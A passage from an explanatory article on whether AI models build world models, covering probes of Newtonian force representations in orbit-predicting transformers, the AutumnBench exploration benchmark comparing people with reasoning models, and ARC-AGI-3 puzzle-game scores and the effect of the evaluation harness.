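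When the repaired network was given 100 past positions, linear probes still read the size and shape of the ellipse from its internal activity more accurately (R² of about 0.998) than the Newtonian force (about 0.9). When it was given only the last two positions, the probes read the force more accurately (about 0.999) than the ellipse (about 0.9).

Newton's laws explain why two positions push the network towards forces. Over a short time *t*, a planet's next position is approximately

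next = 2 × current − previous + acceleration × *t*².

A network given only the current and previous positions needs to work out just the acceleration, which is proportional to the force. A network given a long history can instead fit an ellipse to the past positions and continue along the curve. Its predictions were also more accurate than the two-position network's, because a curve through many points is less sensitive to noise.

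So an ordinary transformer can represent Newtonian forces without having the law of gravity built in, and the original failure isn't evidence that the architecture can't represent them. But Liu and colleagues did not run the inductive bias probe on their networks. They read forces from the networks' internal activity, which doesn't establish that a network would apply Newton's law after fine-tuning on a few examples. It is unknown whether their two-position network would pass the probe.

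Their task was also easier because every orbit had the same sun, so the acceleration depended only on the planet's position. In the original data, the heaviest suns had ten times the mass of the lightest. Two positions reveal a planet's velocity but not how strongly its sun pulls on it, so a network in that setting would need at least three.

The finding still holds that the original network predicted orbits almost perfectly but did not generalise according to Newton's law. Liu and colleagues strengthen the case against judging a world model by its predictions, because their better predictor had the poorer representation of force. But fitting ellipses isn't a mistake here. The planets in both sets of simulations don't pull on each other, so an ellipse describes each orbit exactly and calculating forces would not improve a network's predictions. Newton's law would have a clear advantage in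 systems where the planets disturb one another's orbits.

### Learning the rules of an unfamiliar world

In these experiments, researchers choose the examples, but a person in an unfamiliar place can also press buttons, see what happens and try again. *Benchmarking World-Model Learning with Environment-Level Queries* (Warrier, Nguyen and colleagues, 2025) proposes a test called WorldTest that includes this kind of exploration. The system first explores an environment for any length of time, with no goal or reward, and can reset it at any point. It then faces a task in the same environment or a modified version, and is scored only on this task.

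Their benchmark, AutumnBench, has 43 small grid worlds, including simulations of plant growth and a version of the game Nim. Each world comes with three tasks:

- Choose which of six pictures shows the hidden part of a scene.
- Notice when one of the world's rules changes.
- Reach a given arrangement of objects.

While it explores, the system knows what type of task it will face but not the details, so it can't just memorise a winning series of moves.

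Warrier and colleagues tested 517 people and five reasoning models, including o3, Claude 4 Sonnet and Gemini 2.5 Pro. People scored higher in every world and on every type of task. They also explored differently: resets and waiting to see what would happen each made up about 12.5% of people's distinct actions, but together made up less than 7% of every model's. Claude never used the reset in 31 of the 43 worlds. People often repeated a series of moves after a reset, as if checking a hypothesis. When a hidden-picture task contradicted a rule that a model had learned while exploring, the model often noticed the conflict but still answered by the old rule.

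The comparison favours people. About 20 people attempted each problem, and the "human" score is the 80th percentile of their results, whereas each model had one attempt. On a task scored as right or wrong, the human score is perfect even if only five of the 20 succeed. The researchers chose the 80th percentile because some online participants made little effort, but it overstates how well a typical person did.

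The five models are also well behind current ones, and a similar benchmark shows how fast models have improved. ARC-AGI-3 is a set of puzzle games from the ARC Prize foundation, which maintains the ARC puzzles. Zeng, Wang and colleagues describe the games in *Frontier Models with Our Harness Achieve ~99% on ARC-AGI-3 Public*. At each step, the player receives a 64 × 64 grid of coloured cells and a list of legal actions, but has to work out the rules and the goal by acting. The score compares the number of actions on each level with a human baseline, so random trial and error earns little. A score of 100% means finishing every level at least as efficiently as that baseline.

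The best model scored 0.51% on ARC-AGI-3 when the benchmark came out in March 2026. In May, ARC Prize's *Analyzing GPT-5.5 & Opus 4.7 with ARC-AGI-3* reported 0.43% for GPT-5.5 and 0.18% for Opus 4.7. By November, ARC Prize's *Results* listed GPT-6.2 at 100%.

Much of the improvement depends on the harness, the software that passes observations to a model and stores its notes. With the standard harness, a model carries forward only the notes it writes. A provider adapter also preserves the model's hidden reasoning between steps and condenses long histories. The table combines the leaderboard with the standard scores from ARC Prize's *OpenAI's GPT-6 Astra on ARC-AGI-3* and from Faisal (2026), in *ARC Prize 2026*.

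| Model | Standard harness | Best score on the leaderboard |
|---|---|---|
| Claude Fable 5.2 | 81.2% | 97.7% |
| GPT-6.2 Astra | 70.3% | 100% |
| GPT-6 Astra | 62.7% | 99.95% |
| Gemini 4 Argon | 49.8% | 97.5% |

The harness had already made a large difference to earlier models. OpenAI's *How enabling two settings tripled our scores on the ARC-AGI-3 benchmark* (2026) reports that GPT-5.6 Sol, with its reasoning preserved and its history condensed, solved all six levels of a game in which no leading model had got past the first. Zeng and colleagues had models write each game's rules as a program, check the program against everything observed so far, and plan with it. On the public games, GPT-5.6 Sol scored 13.3% in the official test and 95.4% with this method, with no change to the model. A model that can infer the rules can therefore still score low on such a test because it lost its earlier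 reasoning or had a poor routine for testing ideas.

GPT-6 Astra, for example, scored at least 96.7% at every level of reasoning effort with the adapter, and between 17.5% and 62.7% with the standard harness. The standard scores still measure something relevant, since keeping good notes is arguably part of keeping track of a world. But the adapter scores show that the model could work out the rules of almost every game.

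At its highest reasoning effort and with the adapter, GPT-6 Astra also needed fewer actions than the human baseline on 96% of levels. The baseline is the median number of actions among people who completed the level, from a group of about 500 members of the public. The model kept track of a game by listing objects, coordinates and rules in its notes, using a compact code of its own with entries such as "Turn 5: P=(24,20), empty, facing west". It used these notes to plan its moves. Memorised solutions can't easily explain success in unfamiliar games whose rules the model had to discover.

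In *Hot take on GPT-6 Astra*, Marcus (2026), a longstanding critic of language models, calls the system impressive and says the key question is how robust its symbolic world models are. ARC Prize points out that the games in ARC-AGI-3 have fixed goals and no element of chance, unlike most real situations. In AutumnBench, 17 of the 43 worlds do involve chance. ARC-AGI-3 also scores only how efficiently a model completes levels, so a model needs to learn only the rules that help it win. AutumnBench's questions about hidden areas and changed rules would be a better test of whether it had learned the other rules.
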